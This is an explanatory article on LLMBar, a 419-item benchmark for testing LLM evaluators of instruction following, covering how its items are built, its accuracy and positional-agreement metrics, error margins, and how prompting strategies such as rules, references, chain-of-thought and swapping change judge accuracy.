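# Zhiyuan Zeng on how prompting strategies change the reliability of LLM evaluators

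## What LLMBar tests and how it scores an evaluator

LLMBar is a set of 419 test items that measures how well a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can judge other models' answers. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) released it in October 2023 with the paper *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, and used it to compare several ways of prompting the judging model. Zhiyuan Zeng, the first of the paper's six authors, was then at Tsinghua University and did the work during an internship at Princeton University. Other researchers share his name; this Zeng was a second-year doctoral student at the University of Washington by February 2026, according to a speaker biography from SyFI Lab (2026), a research group there.

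### Why models judge models

Most requests to a chat assistant, such as one for three tips on staying healthy, have no answer key that a program could check the reply against. Researchers have therefore traditionally shown people two replies and asked which is better. That is slow and expensive, and a second group of people may well disagree with the first. A language model can do the same job cheaply. Zeng and colleagues define an "LLM evaluator" as a language model (the base model) combined with a prompting strategy, meaning the instructions and intermediate steps that lead the model to a verdict. Using LLM evaluators was routine by 2025. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Progress Illusion* that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization (training a model on comparisons between answers) relied on a single automatic evaluator, AlpacaEval, for their results.

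Earlier studies found that LLM evaluators are influenced by the order of the answers and favor long answers and outputs from models similar to themselves. Developers who tune a model against such an evaluator will tune it towards these biases. The concern behind LLMBar is that this produces models that sound like capable assistants but are no better at doing what the user asked.

Testing an LLM evaluator requires trustworthy labels, which older collections lacked. Human annotators agreed with each other on 66% of pairs in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, where random choices would agree on half. An evaluator that disagrees with such labels may just have different preferences. LLMBar therefore covers only whether an output follows the instruction, and it includes only pairs where the authors thought one output was objectively better. Base models and prompts that had scored about the same on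 the older collections scored very differently on LLMBar.

### One item, worked through

Each item consists of an instruction $I$, two outputs $O_1$ and $O_2$, and a label $p \in \{1, 2\}$ for the output that follows the instruction. One instruction is "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." A cube has six square faces, so the answer is $6 \times 4^2 = 96$. Output 1 is just "96". Output 2 is a short explanation of how to find the surface area of any cube, ending in the formula $6s^2$.

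The label favours output 1. Output 2 gives a correct formula, and a student might find its explanation more useful, but it never uses the side length given in the instruction. An evaluator that rewards explanation or longer outputs will choose wrongly here.

To build this pair, the authors found a similar instruction in the same dataset, "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?", and used the dataset's answer to it as output 2. For output 1, they gave the original instruction to a small model, LLaMA-7B, and corrected its answer from 144 to 96 by hand.

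### The Natural and Adversarial sets

The Natural set contains 100 pairs from two existing preference collections, AlpacaFarm and LLMEval². The authors heavily filtered and edited them. They discarded one item that asked for a yes-or-no question because both outputs, "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", complied, so the human label reflected only personal taste. In another item, they changed an ambiguous request to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" into a request for a syntactic inversion, and rewrote one output as "Covered with snow were the trees" so that one answer was clearly right.

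The Adversarial set has 319 pairs in which the output that departs from the instruction tends to look better. Its four subsets differ in where that output comes from.

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset | The cube |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a variant instruction that GPT-4 wrote | The user asks about "smaller fish to fry"; the output explains "bigger fish to fry" |
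| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, under orders to write something plausible and unhelpful | The user wants a nickname; the output offers "Nickname" |
| Manual | 46 | The authors | The user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017; the output describes the region at length and omits the referendum |

For Neighbor, a sentence-embedding model scores how close two instructions are in meaning, and the authors take the closest one that still falls below a similarity threshold $\epsilon$:

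$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \text{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \text{sim}(I, I'')$$

Without the threshold, the neighbour might be a paraphrase of $I$, and its answer would be right for $I$ too. A weak model answers $I$ and a stronger source answers the neighbour, so the wrong output usually reads better.

The authors then filtered out the easy candidates. Four evaluators built on ChatGPT judged each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts, and the authors dropped the pair if most were right. At least half the verdicts on every surviving pair were therefore wrong. The authors checked pairs by hand only after this filtering. The cube pair was filtered in the version with 144 in it, so an evaluator that preferred the general formula at that stage was not obviously mistaken. Surviving the filter is thus weaker evidence of difficulty for pairs that the authors later repaired.

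### Accuracy and positional agreement

The evaluator judges every pair twice, the second time with the order of the outputs swapped. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label. Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the evaluator picks the same output both times.

Two hypothetical evaluators show why both accuracy and agreement matter. One always picks whichever output comes first. On each pair it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 50% and its agreement is 0%. The other always picks the polished wrong answer in either order, so its agreement is 100% and its accuracy is 0%. An evaluator that guesses at random would score about 50% on both measures.

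An evaluator that cannot tell the two outputs apart will score close to 50% over many pairs. To score 0%, it must detect something that reliably separates the outputs and then choose the wrong one every time, so reversing its verdicts would make them all correct. Accuracy well below 50% on the Adversarial set therefore indicates that the evaluator systematically favors superficially appealing outputs.

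The two numbers together also give the share of pairs that an evaluator got right in both orders ($R$), wrong in both ($W$), or split ($S$). With accuracy $a$ and agreement $g$ as fractions,

$$S = 1 - g, \qquad R = a - \tfrac{1-g}{2}, \qquad W = 1 - a - \tfrac{1-g}{2}.$$

With a plain prompt that asked for the better output and no explanation, ChatGPT scored 17.9% accuracy and 73.1% agreement on the Neighbor pairs. That works out to 6 of the 134 pairs right in both orders, 36 right in only one, and 92 wrong in both.

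### How large a difference has to be

LLMBar's Adversarial score is the plain average of its four subset scores, so each of the 46 Manual pairs counts almost three times as much as each of the 134 Neighbor pairs. GPT-4 with the plain prompt averages 73.1% this way, while pooling all 319 pairs would give about 71.2%. *VERA* (2026), a paper on training judge models, still uses this equal weighting, over both response orders. LLMBar's overall average gives equal weight to the four subsets and the Natural set.

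The 2023 tables contain no confidence intervals, but a reader can estimate them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For right-or-wrong scores with average $p$ on $n$ items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Here $n$ has to be the number of pairs, because two verdicts on the same pair are not independent. Split pairs score one half, which makes the formula slightly too cautious. It gives these margins, in percentage points:

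| Score | At 50% accuracy | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 100 pairs | ±9.8 | ±7.8 | ±5.9 |
| Adversarial, 319 pairs pooled | ±5.5 | ±4.4 | ±3.3 |
| Adversarial, four subsets weighted equally | ±6.1 | ±4.9 | ±3.6 |
| Manual alone, 46 pairs | ±14.4 | ±11.6 | ±8.7 |

The third row assumes the same accuracy in every subset. Weighting the subsets equally makes the average somewhat less precise, because the small subsets are noisy and count as much as the large ones. The equally weighted average over 319 pairs is as precise as an unweighted average over about 261.

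Even these margins are a little too narrow for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that at 100 items the simple formula's 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a variant that is more reliable near 0% and 100%. GPT-4's score of 93.5% on the Natural set with the plain prompt has a Wilson interval of about 87% to 97%.

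Comparing two prompts on the same base model is somewhat easier than the table suggests. Both prompts face the same pairs, so an unusually hard batch drags both scores down and partly cancels out in the difference. Miller gives the standard error of such a difference as

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of item scores. The LLMBar tables do not give $\rho$. For two Adversarial averages near 80%, the margin on the difference is about ±6.9 points if $\rho$ is 0 and ±4.9 if it is 0.5. A ten-point gain is then hard to put down to luck, and a two-point gain could easily be luck. On the Natural set, GPT-4's scores under nine prompting strategies all fall between 91.5% and 96.0%, too close together to rank the strategies with any confidence.

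*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a more recent paper, does report confidence intervals. It tests newer models on all 419 items. The best, GLM-5.1, scored 90.0%, with a Wilson interval of 86.8% to 92.5%. The small Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3%, but its interval of 41.6% to 51.1% includes 50%, so the score does not establish a bias towards wrong answers. Swapping the order of the outputs still changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in the study.

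### Human agreement and the 2023 models

To check their labels, Zeng and colleagues drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two of the paper's authors who had not curated the data. The two agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs (90%) and 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs (95%). These samples are small, and the Wilson intervals are roughly 70% to 97% for Natural and 86% to 98% for Adversarial.

The paper compares the 95% agreement between people with the evaluators' accuracy, but agreement doesn't directly measure how often people's verdicts match the label. If two people err independently and each is right with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 95% agreement implies that each is right about 97% of the time. On that assumption, the human lead over the best 2023 evaluator, which averaged 82.8% on the Adversarial set, is slightly larger than the paper's comparison suggests.

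The base models were GPT-4, ChatGPT, PaLM2, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and Falcon-180B-Chat. GPT-4 cost thirty times as much to run as ChatGPT, so it mattered in practice whether a better prompt could make a cheaper evaluator reliable. Falcon's judgments depended so much on the order of the outputs that Zeng and his colleagues left it out of their main results. Prompts changed the other models' scores, in some cases by a lot.

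### Limits of the test

ChatGPT's Adversarial scores are low partly because the filter kept pairs on which ChatGPT-based evaluators had done badly. The filter cannot be the whole explanation, though, because LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was not used in the filtering and did about as poorly with the plain prompt, averaging 32.6% on the Adversarial set against ChatGPT's 32.0%.

GPT-4 raises the opposite concern. It wrote the wrong outputs in GPTOut, and the authors warn that it may have an unfair advantage in spotting them. The effect could also go the other way, because a model that favours text like its own would prefer those outputs. GPT-4's results show no obvious advantage. When the authors added written rules to the prompt, GPTOut was its worst subset under six of the eight strategies. They did not investigate this further.

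The authors also assigned the labels themselves, and some are open to argument. In the nickname item, the label favours an output that first asks the user for an interesting fact, because "Nickname" is hardly a genuine nickname. A reader could object that this output answers a request for a nickname with a question. Every item is a single instruction with a single reply, so LLMBar does not test how an evaluator handles a long conversation. A high score also does not establish that the evaluator can catch factual errors or toxic text.

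Tanya Goyal, who co-wrote LLMBar, returned to testing evaluators in *The Progress Illusion* with Xu and colleagues. The paper compared human rankings of systems with those of a widely used evaluator, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.87 across all systems but only 0.20 for systems whose scores were less than two points apart, which is about the size of the improvements that papers usually report. LLMBar tests evaluators on pairs of individual answers rather than on ranking systems, but it is also easier than everyday use in one respect, because every pair has a clear winner.

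## Adding rules, metrics and a reference answer

The plain prompt, which Zeng and colleagues call Vanilla, gives the base model only the instruction and the two outputs, labelled (a) and (b), and asks which is better. The model must reply with a label alone and may not declare a tie. Three of the paper's strategies, Rules, Metrics and Reference, keep this format and add text for the model to use in judging. Rules adds three guidelines written by the authors, which are the same for every item. The text added by Metrics and Reference is self-generated, meaning that the base model writes it for each instruction before judging.

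### What goes into the prompt

The first rule puts precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. The second is that an output should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The third is that the evaluator should avoid bias and that either position is equally likely to hold the better output. On the cube item, the first two rules both favour "96" over the general explanation, which leaves out the number the user wanted and gives a method they did not request. The model still returns only a label, so its reply does not show whether it applied the rules.

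Metrics takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model receives the instruction without the outputs and writes up to three questions to ask about any answer, in order of importance. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4's questions were whether the output gives exactly three tips, whether they are relevant and beneficial, and whether it avoids extra information. An illustrative set for the cube would be "Does the output give the surface area for side length 4?", "Is the number correct?" and "Does the output leave out anything the instruction did not request?" The second call adds these questions to the usual judging prompt. The model does not have to answer them in writing, and its verdict is again a single label, with no score to add up.

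Zeng and colleagues tested Metrics only with Rules, and the prompt for writing the questions already contains the first two rules. GPT-4's third question about the health tips is the second rule applied to that instruction. Metrics is therefore partly a way of making Rules specific.

In the Reference strategy, the model first answers the instruction itself, under a system prompt that calls for concise replies. On the cube item it could, for example, write "The surface area is 96 square units". The judging prompt then includes this answer, described as the work of "a strong AI assistant", with no advice on how to use it. A correct reference makes the cube item easy, because output 1 gives the same number. A wrong reference can make the judgment worse. If the judging model answered 144, as LLaMA-7B did, its reference would contradict the correct output but would not visibly contradict the general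 formula.

Using all three strategies takes three calls for one verdict. The questions and the reference depend only on the instruction, so an evaluator can reuse them when it judges the pair in swapped order. Judging both orders therefore takes four calls per pair, compared with two for Vanilla.

### GPT-4's gains, step by step

GPT-4's accuracy on the Adversarial set, in percent, was as follows:

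| Strategy | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Rules + Metrics | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Rules + Reference | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| All three | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

Adding rules accounts for 7.7 of the 9.7 points gained. That first gain is unlikely to be luck, because its 95% margin of error is about ±7.1 points even if the two prompts' item scores are uncorrelated. The later steps add at most 2.0 points, which is well within the margin of error. The table does not establish that Reference is better than Metrics, or that using both is better than using one.

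The last two-point gain in accuracy looks even smaller given the positional agreement. With Rules alone, GPT-4 was right in both orders on 76.3% of pairs (weighting the subsets equally), and with all three strategies on 76.9%. The share it got wrong in both orders fell from 14.7% to 11.3%, while the share it got right in only one order rose from 9.0% to 11.8%. On balance, the questions and the reference mostly turned consistent errors into verdicts that depend on the order of the outputs.

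GPTOut is the exception to the general improvement, with the full combination scoring 72.3%, below Vanilla's 76.6%. This subset has only 47 pairs, so the drop amounts to four verdicts out of 94. The drop did not appear in a second version of the experiment, in which GPT-4 rated each output separately from 0 to 9 and the higher rating won. There the full combination raised GPTOut from 70.2% to 72.3%. The main pattern did recur in that version. Rules raised the Adversarial average from 74.0% to 80.8%, and all three strategies together raised it to 82.4%.

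Adding worked examples to the prompt made no clear difference. GPT-4 with Rules scored 80.8% with no examples, 79.7% with one and 79.5% with two. The choice of examples may have mattered. In the first, the better output is a sober description of an ophthalmologist's job, and the worse one is a joke about a doctor who "pokes and prods at your eyes". The better output also sounds more professional, so the example doesn't show the model that a polished answer can be wrong.

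Metrics and Reference helped much more on a side test where the evaluator has to work out an answer. Zeng and colleagues wrote two-digit addition problems in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 14 + 15 makes 30. GPT-4 chose the correct sum 21.3% of the time with Rules alone and 93.5% with all three strategies. In ordinary base 10 it went from 63.9% to 94.4%. The paper does not test Metrics and Reference separately here, but Reference is the likelier cause, because it has the model write out the sum beforehand, while a metric such as "Is the sum correct?" does not supply the sum. The gain also depends on the model being able to do the sum, and ChatGPT stayed near 50% in base 9 under both prompts. Most LLMBar items need no calculation, which may be why adding Metrics and Reference helped so little there.

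### The objection to the second rule

Rules may work partly as a hint about the test, because the same people wrote both and the second rule comes close to describing the way many of the wrong outputs fail. The answer about Catalonia includes much that the user did not ask for and omits the referendum. Another Adversarial item asks for "an animal that is commonly kept as a pet". One output names dogs, and the other names dogs, cats and fish. Without the second rule, a careful judge might call that a tie.

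The subset scores are consistent with the objection. Rules added 14.5 points on Neighbor and 9.8 on GPTInst, where the wrong output answers a different instruction and so tends to include the wrong things. They added 1.1 points on GPTOut, where GPT-4's wrong outputs were meant to be plausible but unhelpful. The paper does not test the three rules separately, so the second rule's contribution is unknown.

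LLMBar is designed to test whether evaluators can judge instruction following, so telling an evaluator that criterion is no more a leak than telling a human marker what the marks are for. Vanilla asks only which output is "better", and an evaluator that prefers a clear explanation of cubes has given a defensible answer. This is a good defence of using Rules, but it changes what the 7.7-point gain means. Some of the gain comes from telling GPT-4 which question to answer, and we can't tell from the scores how much comes from GPT-4 answering it more skilfully.

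If the rules were only a hint about LLMBar, they should be of little use on other collections. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *REIFE*, compared LLMBar's prompt with Rules, which they call the base prompt, against the judging prompts of three automatic benchmarks for chat models: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. With GPT-4o as the base model, accuracy in percent was:

| Prompt | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
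|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar base prompt | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| WildBench | 95.5 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 73.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

InstruSum is the most useful column for this question because its 411 pairs are summaries written to a stated requirement, and a different team from LLMBar's built it. The base prompt wins there by 4.8 to 7.6 points, so the rules carry over to at least one other collection that tests instruction following. On MT-Bench, whose labels reflect broader preferences about conversations, the base prompt loses by 3.4 to 4.2 points, though with 200 pairs a gap of that size could be luck. Averaged over 25 open models, the base prompt tied with WildBench's on MT-Bench, trailed Arena-Hard's by 1.4 points and beat AlpacaEval's by 7.6.

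The prompts differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the second rule. The Arena-Hard prompt has the model write its own answer first and then weigh helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and, where needed, creativity. The WildBench prompt relies on a checklist, which GPT-4o wrote for these tests.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Its prompt keeps the general structure of LLMBar's but also tells the model to consider factuality and verbosity. Across 11 open models, average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 67.8% on LLMBar's Adversarial set but fell from 74.6% to 70.9% on MT-Bench. A prompt can apparently raise accuracy on LLMBar by changing which qualities the evaluator favors, and lower it elsewhere for the same reason. Rules suit a developer who wants strict instruction following, but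 someone who wants to predict which reply users will like should first test them on user preference data.

### Questions written by a model and by people

The small gain from Metrics in LLMBar could mean that instruction-specific questions are a weak idea or that the model wrote weak questions. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested a more demanding version of the strategy. GPT-4o wrote the checklists for all eight judging models, which had to mark each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" before giving a verdict. The study tested six methods of writing checklists. Some methods varied the number of items, one had GPT-4o revise its draft, and one told it to keep likely answers in mind.

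On their LLMBar data, using no checklist was the worst of the seven options for six of the eight models, all except GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. If checklists made no difference, each option would come last about one time in seven, so this result suggests that checklists help. It shows little about how much they help, though, and the researchers describe the improvement for small models as slight. No single way of writing checklists was best throughout. Their data included cleaned pairs from three older collections as well as the 419 LLMBar items.

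Furuhashi and colleagues then tried using a checklist only where the model seemed unsure. Each model judged a pair ten times without a checklist, five times in each order, and the checklist was added only if enough of the ten verdicts disagreed. This selective use produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist type. All six checklist types helped GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, five helped Qwen2.5-7B, three helped Qwen2.5-32B, and none helped the other four models. GPT-4o benefited even though at least one other option did worse for it overall than using no checklist.

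*RubricBench*, a test from March 2026, addresses the quality of the questions directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 difficult pairs, many of them with a rejected response that is much longer or better formatted than the preferred one. For each instruction, human experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks without seeing the responses. They therefore worked from the same information that a model has when it writes its own. The researchers kept the judging model fixed and changed only the source of the rubric:

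| Judging model | No rubric | Self-generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven models in the study, human rubrics beat self-generated ones by 22 to 28 points. DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro gained only about three each, close to the 1.2 points GPT-4 gained from Metrics on LLMBar. So the instruction-specific questions were valuable, but the models were bad at coming up with them. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the checks human experts wrote, and more than half of the checks the methods produced matched nothing in the human rubric.

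One instruction, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that notices this and asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that makes up a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails. Sampling more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Rounds of revision also left scores about the same.

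Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, did no better on the same test with its own rubrics (60.3%) than when it judged directly (61.1%). They attribute this to models writing questions that describe a good answer, when the task is to separate two close ones. On the cube item, "Is the explanation clear?" would describe a good lesson on cubes, but only a question about side length 4 would identify the right output.

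To test this, they showed a model many pairs of responses with known preferences, had it propose criteria that distinguish the two responses in each pair, and learned which criteria to apply to which kind of instruction. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judging model, the learned criteria scored 82.8%, compared with 59.0% for self-generated rubrics and 83.1% for human ones. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections that RubricBench drew its items from. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the two sets of pairs are still similar in kind, which probably raised the score. Even so, the judging model could evidently apply good criteria once it had them.

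### References and how to use them

A model that does not know the answer cannot write a good reference of its own. LLMBar's results suggest that a stronger model's answer can make up for this. Zeng and colleagues tested Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model built to rate outputs from 1 to 5, on the Adversarial set. It scored 47.7% without a reference and 59.7% with references written by GPT-4.

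Shi and colleagues looked at references more systematically, with 11 open models of between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Besides the prompts described above, they tested one called RefEval, which includes a reference and explains what to do with it. The evaluator is to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each output matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. Average accuracy in percent was:

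| Prompt | Adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar base prompt | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| With a self-written reference | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| With a GPT-4o reference in the same prompt | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | 67.8 | 70.9 |
| RefEval, with a GPT-4o reference | 74.9 | 76.7 |

Replacing the models' own references with GPT-4o's made no difference on the Adversarial set when the prompt stayed the same. The gain came with RefEval's instructions. The reference shouldn't get credit for all 13.2 points, though, because RefEval's instructions also cover brevity and factual accuracy, and a prompt that covered these without a reference had already reached 67.8%. The remaining 7.1 points are a fairer estimate of the effect of a reference plus directions for using it. RefEval also did better than the base prompt on MT-Bench, so its gain on LLMBar did not come at the expense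 of broader preferences. However, its performance was sensitive to wording, and Adversarial accuracy dropped to 67.2% when the researchers combined RefEval with a list of rules in LLMBar's style.

Prometheus scored 12 points higher with GPT-4's references than with none, even without RefEval's directions. This may be because its input format has a place for a reference, so it may already have learned how to use one.

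A reference from GPT-4o adds less information for stronger judging models, so Shi and colleagues had people correct some of GPT-4o's references by hand and ran RefEval again on the Adversarial set. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% for GPT-4o, from 86.7% to 88.6% for GPT-4.1, from 79.9% to 81.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B and from 82.8% to 84.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each gain amounts to about five or six of the 319 pairs. All four models improved, which is encouraging, but they were tested on the same pairs with the same corrections. GPT-4o's gain is less certain because another table in the paper reports its RefEval accuracy with uncorrected references as 88.9%, which is higher than its score with the corrected ones.

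## Asking for reasoning first and judging in both orders

With Rules, Metrics or Reference, the base model still answers with a bare label. Three other strategies in the LLMBar paper change how it reaches that label. Chain-of-thought (CoT) makes the model write a short explanation first. Swap and synthesize (Swap) makes it judge the pair in both orders and settle any conflict. ChatEval, which comes from a different research group, sets up a discussion between several evaluators. Zeng and colleagues tested all three with Rules in the prompt, so the right baseline is the plain prompt plus Rules. Each cell below gives accuracy and then positional agreement on the Adversarial set, in percent:

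| Strategy, all with Rules | GPT-4 | PaLM2 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 80.8 / 91.0 | 65.2 / 72.1 | 30.6 / 61.3 | 37.1 / 72.0 |
| CoT | 76.6 / 87.6 | 55.1 / 39.6 | 33.2 / 53.0 | 39.0 / 50.6 |
| Swap | 80.1 / 96.0 | 63.2 / 85.5 | 33.3 / 80.1 | 36.7 / 57.4 |
| Swap + CoT | 80.3 / 96.8 | 59.6 / 81.3 | 32.8 / 70.6 | 35.2 / 70.9 |
| ChatEval | 78.9 / 83.0 | – | 34.0 / 63.6 | – |

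### A written explanation before the verdict

The chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt differs from the plain one only in the output format. The model gives a brief explanation, then ends with a fixed sentence naming the better output. It must not name the winner at the start, because the explanation would then only justify a choice the model had already made.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.2 points and PaLM2's by 10.1, while it raised ChatGPT's by 2.6 and LLaMA-2's by 1.9. Only PaLM2's change is clearly too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about ±8 points even if the item scores under the two prompts are uncorrelated.

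ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 made small gains in accuracy, but they got fewer pairs right in both orders. That share fell from 23.1% to 14.3% for LLaMA-2 and from 11.3% to 9.7% for ChatGPT. Their accuracy still rose because many pairs they had got wrong in both orders were now wrong in only one. On the Natural set, CoT lowered accuracy for all four models, by 1 point for GPT-4 and by 5 to 10 points for the others.

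Zeng and colleagues read the explanations and report that they often showed a stronger bias towards the superficially better output. On the Catalonia item, for example, an explanation might praise the long answer for its background detail and then choose it. A stronger bias of this kind should increase the share of pairs that a model gets wrong in both orders, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is more polished. With CoT, GPT-4's share rose slightly, from 14.7% to 17.2%. PaLM2's fell from about 21% to 15%, while the share of pairs on which its verdict depended on the order rose from 28% to 60%. So PaLM2's problem was mostly instability, which a bias towards polish doesn't explain.

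A side test called Negation shows another way explanations can go wrong. Zeng and colleagues took an instruction with one helpful and one unhelpful answer and added a prefix asking for an unhelpful answer, which reversed the correct label. ChatGPT-0301, the March 2023 version, scored 84.7% with Rules and 29.7% with CoT added. PaLM2 dropped from 80.5% to 51.7%. Their explanations often didn't account for the prefix and gave accurate reasons for preferring the helpful answer, which was now the wrong one. The models could tell which answer was helpful; without the prefix, ChatGPT-0301 scored 97.5% with CoT.

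CoT hurt some models on Negation but helped others. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is used in the main results, rose from 20.3% to 33.1%, and LLaMA-2 rose from 5.9% to 19.5%. Both remained far below chance, so they were still mostly choosing the helpful answer.

Reasoning was more useful when the judgment required a calculation. On the addition problems, CoT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3% in base 10 but made almost no difference in base 9 (21.3% to 22.2%).

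Newer models may benefit more from being asked for an explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the request for a detailed explanation from its prompt. Most judges became less consistent, and Qwen3-30B's consistency on hard pairs worsened by 52%. A few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly on those pairs. On LLMBar, by contrast, adding an explanation lowered agreement for all four models. However, the 2025 paper measured consistency rather than accuracy.

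### Swap, step by step

Swap builds on CoT:

1. The model explains and judges the pair with output 1 first.
2. It does the same with output 2 first.
3. If both verdicts name the same output, that output wins.
4. If they conflict, the model gets a new prompt, which describes the two explanations as a debate between two assistants. The prompt contains the instruction, both outputs, the rules and the two explanations, each under a heading that states which output it favours. The model replies with a label alone.

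On the cube item, the model might argue in one explanation that "96" is exactly what the user requested, and in the other that the general formula is more informative. "Output (a)" referred to a different output in each of the first two calls, so the labels in the explanations have to be made consistent before the last step presents the two arguments together. In the Swap + CoT variant, the model also explains its final decision.

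Swap takes two calls to reach a verdict if the first two judgments agree and three if they conflict, while the plain prompt takes one. GPT-4's first two judgments conflicted on about 12% of Adversarial pairs, so it averaged about 2.1 calls per pair, and PaLM2 averaged about 2.6. Measuring Swap's own positional agreement requires running the final step in both orders too, which brings a conflicting pair to four calls.

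Swap raised GPT-4's agreement from 91.0% to 96.0% and left its accuracy about the same. It never changes a verdict on which the first two judgments agree, so comparing its scores with CoT's reveals what each model did with the conflicts. The calculation assumes that the explanations were the same in both experiments, which is likely because Zeng and colleagues ran the models without random sampling. As percentages of all Adversarial pairs, with the four subsets weighted equally:

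| Base model | Conflicts after CoT | Settled correctly | Settled wrongly | Still dependent on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| PaLM2 | 60.4 | 31.0 | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| ChatGPT | 47.0 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 19.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | 49.4 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 42.6 |

When GPT-4 had to choose between two opposing arguments, it was right about eleven times out of twelve. PaLM2 was right about two times out of three, and ChatGPT did no better than chance. For GPT-4, though, the review mostly corrected errors that CoT had introduced, which is why Swap is about as accurate as a plain verdict plus Rules.

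According to the paper's summary, Swap significantly improves agreement, but LLaMA-2's agreement fell from 72.0% with Rules alone to 57.4% with Swap, and Falcon's fell from 38.2% to 33.6%. Both models had become much less consistent when they wrote explanations, and Swap starts from those explanations. LLaMA-2 then failed to settle most of the conflicts. On four of the five side tests, its accuracy and agreement were the same under Swap as under CoT, so the review settled nothing. This would happen if LLaMA-2 always chose the same position, (a) or (b), regardless of which output was in it. When it had to explain its final decision, agreement returned to 70.9%, but accuracy fell to 35.2%.

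### Consistent and wrong

Judging in both orders does not expose a bias towards length or polish. ChatGPT's agreement between the two orders rose from 61.3% with Rules to 80.1% with Swap, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders also rose, from 50.1% to 56.8%. GPT-4 had the same problem to a lesser extent. With Swap + CoT, it gave the same verdict in both orders on all 100 Natural pairs, and six of those verdicts were wrong.

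A developer who only wants protection against order effects can use less computation by running the plain prompt with Rules in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ. This always takes two calls and requires no explanations. Swap is worth the extra computation if every pair needs a winner and the model is good at settling conflicts, as GPT-4 was.

In ChatEval, several evaluators, each prompted to play a different role, debate the pair and then take turns giving a final preference. With GPT-4, it had 78.9% accuracy and 83.0% agreement, the lowest agreement of the nine strategies Zeng and colleagues tried on that model. It did better than Rules alone on Neighbor (82.5% against 78.7%) and worse on GPTOut (68.1% against 77.7%). The roles may have added less variety than a panel of people would, because the same base model plays all of them. Liu and colleagues later found that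 debates between roles had the lowest self-agreement of 15 methods across 25 open models.

### Models trained to reason

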